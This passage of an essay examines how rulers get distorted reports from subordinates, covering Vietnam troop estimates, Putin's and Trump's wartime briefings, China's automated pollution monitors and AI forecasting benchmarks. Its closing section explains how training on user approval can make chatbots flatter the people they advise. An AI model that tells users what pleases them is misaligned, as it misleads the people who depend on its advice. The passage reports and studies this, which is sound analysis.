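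Sam Adams, a young CIA analyst, noticed that if the Viet Cong were losing as many men to death and desertion as MACV reported, they should soon have been unable to fight. According to a CIA review of his biography, he looked for an explanation in captured documents and concluded that there were two or three times as many Viet Cong as the official tables showed. In Phu Yen province, American estimates gave 1,400 communists, while the Viet Cong's own records listed 11,000, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. In August 1966 Adams circulated the first of many memoranda, arguing that the national estimate might be 200,000 too low. By December he put enemy strength at 600,000.

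Many of Adams's colleagues largely agreed with him, though he later presented himself as a lone voice. Harold Ford's CIA history of the dispute shows that the agency told the State Department in May 1967 that the total was probably around 500,000. MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, had reached a similar view of the irregulars and was ready to raise the estimate for them by more than half. MACV's commander, William Westmoreland, blocked the change. Gains Hawkins, who ran the count, privately told a CIA analyst that he too believed the 500,000 figure but had orders to stay below 300,000.

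MACV had some professional reasons for its lower number. It relied heavily on South Vietnamese sources and, unlike the CIA, generally did not use intercepted radio messages. Its officers also argued that part-time village militia were hard to count and had little military value. But their cables to one another were mostly about publicity. Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in August 1967 that a total above 420,000 would lead reporters to a "gloomy conclusion", after months in which "we have been projecting an image of success". He proposed leaving the militia out of the count. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told the CIA's negotiator, George Carver, over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point".

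Carver had gone to Saigon that September to settle the matter. After several days of argument, he cabled Washington that MACV was stonewalling under orders, but he then gave in. The agreed estimate was 249,000 troops and 85,000 political cadres, with no number for the militia. Participants later disagreed about whether Richard Helms, the CIA's director, had ordered him to compromise. Helms was already fighting the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he did not want another quarrel.

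The formal intelligence estimate, published on 13 November, gave an even lower figure of at most 208,000 regular troops and guerrillas, compared with roughly 300,000 a year earlier. Most of the fall came from a change in what was counted. This was acknowledged in the text, but the summary and its table made it look as if enemy forces had shrunk. Eight days later Westmoreland told journalists in Washington that the enemy was certainly losing.

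### The Tet Offensive

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals and broke into the grounds of the American embassy in Saigon. The CIA's Saigon office had expected something like this. Its analyst Bob Layton wrote three papers the previous November and December, drawing on prisoners' statements and captured documents. In the second, dated 8 December, he predicted attacks throughout the country that would probably determine the future of the war. Carver forwarded it to Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, but added in a note that it was not the agency's considered view and that it rested on questionable assumptions. Analysts at headquarters agreed with Carver.

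The low estimates made such warnings harder to believe. By then the pressure had also affected the figures for regular troops, where there was no dispute about who counted as a soldier. On 31 January MACV put the strength of North Vietnamese units in the south at 55,744 men. Within a month it quietly raised that figure to 77,800, and by July to 93,501. Moïse thinks an honest count in January might have made the attack less of a surprise.

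Carver later defended the compromise by arguing that the agreed numbers must have been about right because the communists could not follow up their offensive. Tet was a military defeat for them, and the Viet Cong lost very heavily. But they and the North Vietnamese then kept up intense fighting for 21 weeks, with an average of 403 Americans killed each week. That is hard to reconcile with an army as small as MACV had described.

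In March a general told the president's outside advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. One of them, Arthur Goldberg, asked "Who, then, are we fighting?" after comparing the enemy's reported strength with its reported losses and finding that almost nobody should have been left.

### What Johnson knew

President Lyndon Johnson had heard plenty of pessimism about the war. In February 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey privately sent him a harsh critique of the decision to expand it. CIA reports repeatedly questioned the bombing, and by 1967 McNamara himself doubted that the war was going well. Johnson must also have known that the strength figures were disputed. Rostow had warned him that the press might "latch on to previous underestimate", and Helms told him in November that he had considered not publishing the new estimate.

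Johnson's staff also filtered what he read. In September 1967 Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only favourable developments in Vietnam, saying the president wanted some useful intelligence for a change. Helms sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture of the war. According to a CIA analyst who worked on Vietnam, Rostow removed the note before giving Johnson the list. This was a selection failure, but Johnson had encouraged it by making his preferences clear.

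Johnson could know that a number was disputed without believing that the war was going badly. When most of his outside advisers turned against the war in March 1968, he was shocked and demanded to know whether the briefers had "poisoned the well". He seems to have discounted the gloomy reports for political reasons and then partly believed the cheerful ones. A better body count would have helped him little. An honest estimate of enemy strength might have helped more, because it would have undermined the claim of progress on which the cheerful reports depended.

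The free press both contributed to the distortion and helped expose it. MACV held the estimate down partly because it expected any higher number to reach the newspapers, and military planners then had to use a number chosen for the public. But the press also uncovered the distortion much sooner than anyone exposed Mao's harvest figures. The New York Times published leaked documents about the dispute on 19 March 1968, seven weeks after Tet began, and Adams made his charges in a magazine in 1975.

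In 1982 a CBS documentary accused MACV of deliberately distorting its estimates, and Westmoreland sued. Moïse, in his bibliography of the dispute, agrees that MACV distorted the estimates but rejects the programme's implication that this kept the president in ignorance. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, but by then the trial had made public many of the cables in which his officers explained why the estimates had to stay low.

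## What leaders were told about the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The evidence about what Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump were told about the wars in Ukraine and Iran comes mostly from leaks, rival governments and official denials, because no court case has made the records public. The Vietnam cables, by contrast, became public because a general sued a television network.

Both men could check what their subordinates told them far more easily than Stalin or Mao could. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, newspapers printed satellite pictures of Russian troops near the border. In 2026 the American press reported Iranian strikes on American bases within days. Such reporting made some lies harder to keep up, but satellite pictures can't show whether a population is willing to fight, and a president can still ignore or disbelieve what they do show.

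### What Russia expected in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 expecting to win quickly. That November, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, published a study co-written by a Ukrainian general. It found that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion and aimed to annex Ukraine by August. On 26 February, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then took it down. Yijing's staff had also written their victory announcement before the attack on Ningbo in 1842.

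It is harder to establish who gave Putin this expectation. Most accounts blame the FSB, Russia's main security service, whose Fifth Service was responsible for Ukraine. Greg Miller and Catherine Belton reported in the Washington Post in August 2022 that the FSB had assured the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would fall quickly, and that FSB officers were confident enough to arrange apartments in the city. They also reported that in a prewar poll for the FSB, 84% of Ukrainians said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation. If their account is right, the FSB had good evidence of Ukrainian opinion, but it was lost somewhere between the pollsters and Putin. However, the account relies heavily on Ukrainian and Western security officials, and nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether Putin saw the poll.

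Soon after the invasion, the journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan reported that the head of the Fifth Service, Sergei Beseda, was under house arrest, which suggested that Putin felt deceived. But in March 2025 Beseda represented Russia in talks with American officials, so either the report was wrong or Putin had forgiven him.

The meeting of Putin's security council on 21 February 2022 is better documented, because the Kremlin broadcast it. The members discussed whether to recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Putin said he had not asked for their opinions beforehand, then called them to a lectern one by one. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported bringing the regions into Russia, and Putin told him they were not discussing that.

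Naryshkin looked as if he was trying to guess the approved answer, but the meeting was partly staged, and nobody there debated a full invasion. The Financial Times later reported that even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If so, many people who might have objected never had the chance.

American intelligence was right about the invasion but also badly wrong about the fighting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Making sense of John Ratcliffe's trip to Moscow* (2026) describes how the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow in November 2021 to tell the Kremlin that Washington knew of the plan. But many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that doubting the Ukrainians' will to fight had been "a bad assessment on my part". Berrier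 had no reason to fear Putin, so part of the error was probably a measurement failure, and an honest and well-equipped adviser might have told Putin much the same thing about Kyiv as the FSB reportedly did.

### Putin's own convictions

The FSB's reports may have repeated what Putin already believed about Ukraine. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people whom outsiders had divided, and any FSB officer could read it to learn what he hoped to hear. If so, his opinion shaped the reports rather than the other way round, and it is a mistake to blame the FSB for the invasion.

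Reuters reported in September 2022 that around the time the war began, Putin's aide Dmitry Kozak had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it. Reuters cited three people close to the Russian leadership; the Kremlin said the report had no relation to reality. On 3 February 2022, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired Russian colonel, warned in a Moscow military weekly that nobody in Ukraine would greet the Russian army with flowers and that predictions of an easy victory were foolish.

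Putin's conduct after the invasion also suggests that false reports were not its main cause. By April 2022 he knew that Kyiv had not fallen, yet in September he called up 300,000 reservists. If he had gone to war only because he expected it to be easy, he would probably have looked harder for a way out. This argument is not decisive, because losing a war is usually more dangerous for a ruler than avoiding one. The FSB's reports may still have persuaded Putin that a small force was enough, even if he had already decided that Ukraine should not be independent.

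### Reports from the front

On 30 March 2022 the White House said it had information that Putin "felt misled by the Russian military" and that his senior advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth. The next day Jeremy Fleming, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also said that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth, but that the extent of the misjudgement must be "crystal clear to the regime". The Kremlin replied that the Americans did not understand how Putin made decisions. Neither Western government published its evidence, and both stood to gain if Putin came to distrust his generals.

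Russia's own statements give some support to one part of the American account, an official's claim that Putin had not known the army was using conscripts in Ukraine. On 8 March Putin said publicly that no conscripts were fighting there. The next day the defence ministry admitted that some were and that Ukraine had captured several of them, and the Kremlin announced an investigation into who had disobeyed the president's orders. Putin may have been misinformed, but he may also have been lying.

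At an annual forum in California in December 2022, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said Putin was becoming better informed about his army's difficulties but might still lack "a full picture" (Arise News, *US intel chief thinking optimistically for Ukraine forces*). At the same forum four years later, CIA director John Ratcliffe said Putin had been getting "rosier assessments" of the war than American intelligence supported (Lister, 2026, *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*).

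The Kremlin released a rare public example of such a report on 20 November 2025. In the footage, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin that Russian troops had taken the city of Kupiansk. Three weeks later Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, filmed himself at the entrance to the city. Putin dismissed the video and called Zelensky an actor. Putin had access to public evidence that Gerasimov's claim was doubtful, but it is still unclear whether he believed the claim or merely found it useful.

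It is also unclear whether Putin believed what he told the American envoy Steve Witkoff in October 2026. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the president had given Witkoff an "objective picture" in which Russia held the initiative. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin fed Steve Witkoff false front picture to claim fake strategic initiative* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, disputed this, calculating that Ukraine had liberated about 1,080 square kilometres since January. The institute blamed a culture of lying in the Russian army, which would mean Putin was himself misled. But it also described the exaggerations as a deliberate effort to persuade the West that Ukraine was about to collapse, which would mean he was using the false reports.

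Ratcliffe had tried to give the Russians a franker account in August 2026, when he flew to Moscow and delivered a bleak assessment of Russia's prospects to Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, according to DT Next's *Secret mission CIA chief's stark warning to Russia on Ukraine war*. The Kremlin said Ratcliffe did not meet Putin but that Putin was informed of the contacts, according to Associated Press' *The Kremlin says the CIA director held talks in Moscow* (2026). The warning came from outside the Russian reporting chain, but it still had to pass through the head of the agency that people blamed for the original mistake. Like Stalin, Putin also had reason to be suspicious, because the government sending the warning wanted him to act on it, in this case by negotiating. In December the Kremlin publicly questioned Ratcliffe's view of the battlefield, according to EconoTimes' *Kremlin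 Questions CIA Director’s Ukraine Battlefield Assessment* (2026).

### Trump's daily video of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader in the opening strikes. Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the region and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 7 April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but it collapsed in July, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026).

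In late March, Katherine Doyle, Courtney Kube and Dan De Luce of NBC News reported that military officials had made Trump a video every day since the war began. The video usually ran about two minutes and showed the biggest successful strikes of the previous 48 hours. The reporters' sources were three current American officials and a former one, one of whom described the clips as "stuff blowing up". Three of the four said some of Trump's allies worried he might not be "receiving — or absorbing" the complete picture, according to a passage quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*.

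One official defended the format by saying that "we can't tell him every single thing that happens", according to The Daily Beast. That is true, but the same official said that the videos leaned towards successes because those got a better response from the president's aides. The officers making the videos could mislead the president without being ordered to and without lying, just by noticing what the aides liked.

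A president can learn almost nothing from a video like this about how a war is going. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets between 28 February and 7 April, or about 670 in an average 48 hours. If each clip lasted ten seconds, a two-minute video would show 12 strikes, fewer than one in fifty. The editors could find 12 impressive explosions whether 600 of the strikes had succeeded or only 100. The video also left out what Iran was doing. CBS News reported in November that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites (cited in Willis, 2026, *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video hours after devastating Iran war*).

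NBC's main example was an Iranian strike on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, which hit five American refuelling planes. According to one official, nobody briefed Trump about it. He learned of it from the media, asked, and was told that the planes were not badly damaged. The Wall Street Journal had described them as damaged but not destroyed, according to Raw Story's *‘They want us to lose the war’* (2026). The next day Trump posted that four of the five had "virtually no damage" and accused the newspapers of wanting America to lose. His account did not differ much from the Journal's. If the damage was slight, leaving the strike out of a briefing was defensible, though a president might reasonably want to know that Iran could hit five refuelling planes on the ground.

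The news, which gave Trump information independently of the military, also misled him. Trump said he had seen a video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in flames and called a general, who told him that Iran had made the video with AI.

### The White House reply

Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called the suggestion that Trump lacked a full account of the war "an absolutely false assertion" from someone who had not been in the room. She told NBC that Trump "actively seeks and solicits the opinions of everyone in the room" and expects complete honesty from his advisers.

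NBC's sources support part of this. They said Trump also received updates from senior military and intelligence advisers, talked almost daily with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and often spoke with Gulf leaders. He took dozens of calls from journalists. The headline of Raw Story's *Trump in 'cocoon of ignorance' as aides intentionally shield him from Iran* (2026) goes well beyond this evidence, since none of the NBC passages the article quotes shows that aides intended to keep him ignorant.

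The number of people Trump spoke to is only partly reassuring, because one of them, Netanyahu, had urged him to attack and wanted the campaign to continue. Trump's question about the refuelling planes supports Leavitt's claim that he asks for information, but he could ask only because newspapers had reported the strike. Machiavelli's counsellors, who spoke only when asked, likewise could not tell a prince about a problem he didn't know to ask about.

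Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly feared that aides were giving Trump a "rose-colored view" of how Americans saw the war. *Trump Might End His War But The Rest Of The World May Pay* (Cortellessa, 2026), a report for TIME, attributes this account to two White House sources and says she urged aides to be "more forthright with the boss" about the war's political and economic risks. Her reported concern was public opinion, so it does not confirm that Trump misunderstood the fighting.

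Her message seems to have reached him. In the third week of the war, she and a few other aides told Trump in the Oval Office that his pollster had found the war increasingly unpopular and that a longer war would hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Two advisers and two members of Congress later told TIME that he wanted to wind the campaign down. In a speech on 1 April, he promised both to finish soon and to hit Iran extremely hard for another two or three weeks.

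### Warnings Trump received

Trump had also heard serious objections before the war. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the possible harm, but that people outside the White House argued more loudly for war. Vice President J.D. Vance opposed the attack more strongly than anyone else in the inner circle, and Trump mentioned Vance's opposition at dinner on the evening the operation began.

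The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had argued that Iran would retaliate only mildly, as it had after earlier American attacks. A person familiar with his thinking told TIME that the scale of the response surprised Hegseth. The Pentagon denied this and said it had prepared for every possible Iranian response. If the anonymous account is right, Hegseth believed the mistaken forecast he gave Trump, so being franker would not have improved it.

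What Trump was told about missile stocks is the closest thing in this war to a traceable distortion. Caine warned him beforehand that American stocks could not sustain a long conflict. In the first month, American forces fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 1,000 air-defence interceptors. *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (The Washington Post, 2026) cites two people familiar with the exchange, who said that Trump confronted Hegseth at the end of July about why he had been misled over the shortages, which Trump thought "had been fixed". Hegseth reportedly blamed his deputy. Leavitt said the exchange "literally never happened", and the Pentagon denied that Hegseth had misled anyone.

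If both the warning and the quarrel took place, Trump had an accurate report in February and a false impression by July. The leaks don't show why. Someone may have reassured him in between, or he may have taken announcements of new production contracts to mean new missiles, which can take two years to build. He may also have wanted someone to blame.

By the summer Trump was hearing bad news directly. Gulf leaders and several Republicans urged him to end the war, while he asked aides why Iran was not giving in, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Oval Office Iran war warning that Trump ignored is leaked*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

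### Two possible selection failures

In the Iran case, there were accurate reports near the top: the military knew about the refuelling planes, and Caine knew about the missile stocks. The video, taken alone, was a misleading selection from those reports. Whether everything Trump heard was also a misleading selection depends on what was in the classified briefings. No one has traced a particular decision of his to the clips.

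The Russian case is nearly the reverse of the American one. Putin's decision to invade Ukraine closely matches what a leader who wrongly expected an easy victory would do, but it is unclear how much accurate information about Ukrainian resistance reached anyone near him. Fear is also a more plausible cause of distorted advice in Moscow, where officials risk prison, than in Washington, where they mostly risk their jobs and can leak to the press. Robert Axelrod thinks sycophancy contributed to both wars, and Egorov and Sonin had Putin in mind when they modeled rulers who prefer loyal deputies to able ones, but neither view is based on the documents needed to test it.

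Those documents may take a long time to appear. CBS News' *Trump administration calls itself the most transparent* (2026) found in August that the administration was giving the public less information about the Iran war even as the war's costs rose. The CIA did not release Lyndon Johnson's daily intelligence briefs until 2015, and Russia has published nothing comparable about Putin.

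## Machine measurement and forecasts that do not depend on subordinates

When inspectors came to check Ryazan's meat deliveries in 1959, the region's leader got Moscow to recall them. He could not have stopped a satellite from taking measurements. If a ruler can measure a harvest or the damage to an air base without asking the officials responsible, they have much less to gain by lying, and the ruler can find out the truth even if they lie. This is the strongest reason to expect technology to correct distorted reports, and some of the best evidence for it comes from air pollution in China.

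### China's automated air monitors

By the early 2010s China's central government was judging city officials partly on air quality, but it relied on readings from the cities' own environmental bureaus and did not check them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing posted its own hourly readings on Twitter. These were usually higher than the official ones, and people began to doubt the government's figures.

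The government then connected the monitors to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time and updated the public figures hourly. It told 74 cities to switch by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2019), Greenstone, He and colleagues used the switch to test whether officials had been lying. They looked at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide, which usually decided a city's pollution score. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, and joining the network would not make a city's air dirtier that day, so a sudden jump in the readings would mean that the earlier ones had been too low.

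At 654 stations in 123 cities, recorded PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre right after the switch to automated monitoring, or 35% of the later average of 99.5 micrograms. Satellite measurements of haze and the monitors at American consulates showed no jump. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched exactly on the deadline, where officials were less likely to have picked a convenient date to hide earlier underreporting. The second group of cities switched a year after the first, so the researchers compared the two groups during 2013 and found that the higher readings lasted.

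Greenstone and colleagues kept the 35% estimate when they published the study in a journal in 2022. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with other weather data and got similar results.

The results varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities that the researchers could test separately, 33 showed a clear jump, and in 12 it was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and dirtier cities tended to under-report more. Recorded sulphur dioxide, which rarely affected a city's score, did not clearly change, so officials seem to have falsified mainly the number that affected their careers.

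### Tampering with sensors

Officials could no longer edit the readings, but their bureaus still ran the stations. In late 2016 the central government handed about 1,500 stations to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that local governments then gave significantly more contracts to the firm that ran their own city's stations. After a city signed such a contract, its ground readings fell while satellite measurements stayed the same.

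Yang (2026), in comments on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, gives a rough estimate that this collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned. If the upper figure is right, those cities would have had cleaner air without the reform.

Yang also describes a 2018 case in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. Environmental officials and the firm's staff blocked the sensors' air inlets, sprayed water on them, pointed electric fans at them and restarted the equipment at night, which lowered the readings by 30% to 50%. The police detained 16 people, and a former director of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years.

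The Linfen case proves that tampering happened, but it is harder to say how common it was. Yang points out that the satellite data average the air over areas about ten kilometres across. If a city moved its polluters a few kilometres from a station, the ground reading would fall and the satellite figure would not, even though nobody had touched the sensor. A city might also hire the firm because the firm was already working there. Even a corrupt city now had to pay for a contract, whereas before it could change a number for free.

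An accurate sensor can still mislead. According to *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, local governments concentrated their efforts near the automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2%. River monitors have a similar weakness. They detect only pollution from upstream, so an official who wants a better reading has no reason to clean up the factories downstream. Goodhart's law applies in both cases, even though the instruments are accurate. The central government could easily mistake an accurate measurement of the air around a station for a measurement of the whole city.

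Officials in democracies face the same temptation. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert.

Researchers found most of these tricks by comparing two sources that were not under the same official's control, such as a ground station and a satellite. A ruler who replaces dishonest officials with a single network of sensors still has to trust whoever maintains the sensors.

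### Night lights and reported growth

Satellites can also check claims about whole economies. Towns, roads and factories generally give off more light at night as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't easily fake that.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared changes in night light with the GDP growth that governments reported. Suppose a 10% increase in light usually goes with 3% reported growth in democracies but 4% in autocracies. Either the autocracies' economies grow in ways that produce less light, or their governments exaggerate. Martinez concluded that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by about 35%. On that estimate, an autocracy that really grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

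In an earlier draft, Martinez found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and access to electricity could not explain the gap. The gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he said the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. This pattern is hard to explain if autocracies' economies merely produce less light.

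A second objection is that democracies, the comparison group, may over-report growth too. Chan and co-authors find that they do, and that an overstatement of about 1% goes with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intend to support the government. If so, the 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and the full overstatement by autocracies would be larger.

The method also can't detect equal cheating, in which officials exaggerate output by the same proportion every year.

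Night light is too imprecise a measure to show that a particular government lied about growth in a particular year. For countries with poor statistics, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil recommend in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* giving night light and official figures roughly equal weight. If the government reports growth of 8% and night light indicates 4%, the best estimate is about 6%.

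It is also unclear how many of these rulers were deceived. A government that inflates its growth figures for voters or foreign lenders may know the real ones, as Stalin knew the real result of the 1937 census. Data on night lights would help a ruler only if the exaggeration began lower down, in the provinces, as sometimes happens. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. He reportedly preferred electricity use, rail freight and bank loans.

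### Harvests, suspicious figures and complaints

AI lets a government estimate things that no instrument measures directly. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict PM10 from the weather and satellite measurements of haze. Its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in the automated readings. They applied it to the years before the switch to automated monitoring and estimated that the true average had been 29% higher than the one officials reported.

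Researchers estimate harvests in a similar way, from the colour and growth of crops in satellite images. In 2022 the research programme NASA Harvest estimated that farmers in Ukraine had harvested 26.6 million tons of wheat, about a fifth of it in areas outside Kyiv's control, where its officials could not count the crop. Such a check would have exposed the false grain yields reported during the Great Leap Forward within a season. Satellite images can also show whether a refuelling plane at an air base has burned, but not whether a dented one can still fly.

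These methods need training data that has not been falsified. The air pollution network worked because the researchers trained it on readings that officials could no longer edit. If they had trained it on the earlier readings, it would have learned to predict what officials reported, including the false figures. A crop model trained on yields that provinces had exaggerated would also overestimate, and its estimates would look like independent confirmation of the provinces' reports.

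Software can also search official statistics for signs of fabrication, such as numbers that vary too little or cluster just on the right side of a target. After the Chinese monitors switched to automatic reporting, the standard deviation of monthly PM10 rose by about 42%. Earlier researchers had found that Chinese cities' pollution scores fell suspiciously often just below the limit of 100. The new network also sends an automatic alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflict.

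But many of the historical frauds could be detected without clever software. Sam Adams doubted the Viet Cong figures, and a Soviet statistical official doubted Ryazan's, but neither man had the power to make his superiors act. An automatic alert doesn't have that power either.

Language models might make more difference with complaints, because the obstacle there was often the amount of reading. The Soviet party control commission investigated only about one petition in ten. A language model could read all of them and pick out, for example, every letter that described farms and shops exchanging false receipts. But it could not read letters that local police intercepted, and it would have to give little weight to denials that local leaders had organised.

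### How forecasters are scored

A ruler also needs to know what is likely to happen next. Researchers test AI forecasters against superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it collapses, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

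The Brier score penalizes flattery. A forecaster who believes a ceasefire has a 70% chance of lasting, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he says 90% because the president wants it to last, his expected score worsens to 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%. The boss's guess, which Prendergast's worker did well by matching, has no effect on a Brier score.

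A long record of scores would also help a ruler who rejects accurate warnings because he distrusts their source, since it would show how often that source has raised false alarms.

### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing forecasting test that draws some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as economics and conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an early round in which superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). Someone who gave the actual outcome of every question a 72% chance would score about the same as the superforecasters, and someone who gave it 68% would score about the same as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench now also adjusts for question difficulty and converts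 the results to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

By July 2026 AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to combine them. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

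Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. Superforecasters do better in teams, but they made these predictions in 2024 mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Many of the questions were also fairly easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. And AI systems may be copying the markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect match.

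The copying matters a good deal to a ruler, who needs answers to some questions that have no betting market. Thousands of people bet on what the American central bank will do, but there is no market on whether a particular governor is hiding a famine.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs new contests between people and AI systems, so its comparisons do not rely on old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. According to Metaculus, professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding more machines does not help if most are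 mediocre.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support him. On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI systems are probably about as good as the experts. They are also much cheaper and faster than a team of superforecasters, which can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

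### Questions about what to do

Most decisions depend on conditional questions. A president considering a war wants to know what will happen if he attacks and what will happen if he does not. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

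Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead a ruler to a bad decision. Suppose countries whose rulers dismiss their generals usually lose their wars. A forecaster could correctly predict defeat if the general goes, but the ruler may be dismissing him because the war is already going badly, and keeping him might not help. To find out whether the dismissal itself causes defeat, researchers would have to replay history with only that decision changed. The institute is doing this kind of replay in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where it can reload a saved game and change one decision. Good results there would be encouraging, though real wars are harder to predict.

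Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, so it may not carry over to political advice. Forecasting contests are on the verifiable side, because the questions are precise and the answers eventually become known. But a ruler often doesn't know which question to ask, and never learns how a rejected plan would have turned out.

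Rational sycophants can leave a plan's small chance of disaster out of their advice without lying. A good forecaster that gains nothing from the plan has no reason to omit that risk, so it could still help if someone asks about the disaster.

### Loyalty, morale and intentions

Camera images can be used to count tanks, but they are poor evidence of how anyone intends to use them. The German buildup near the Soviet border in 1941 was consistent with either an invasion or a bluff. In 2022, American officials foresaw Russia's invasion but misjudged the Ukrainians' will to fight. An AI forecaster given the same reports might well have reached the same conclusions as those officials.

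A government can measure morale and loyalty by asking people, but fear distorts the answers. Suppose 40% of a population supports the ruler, and 70% of the rest claim to out of fear. A survey will show 82% support. If real support then halves to 20%, the survey will still show 76%. The ruler might attribute the six-point drop to chance. A language model that analysed private messages could give a more accurate estimate at first, but people who learned that the government was reading their messages would soon write more carefully.

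## AI advisers that agree with the person they advise

The chatbots that people ask for advice are trained partly on whether people liked their answers, which can reward flattery. Scoring an AI forecaster on what happens next does not.

### How training on approval teaches agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then refine it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure:

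1. The model trains on ideal answers that people or other models have written.
2. It receives prompts and writes its own answers.
3. Reward signals rate those answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.
4. The developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

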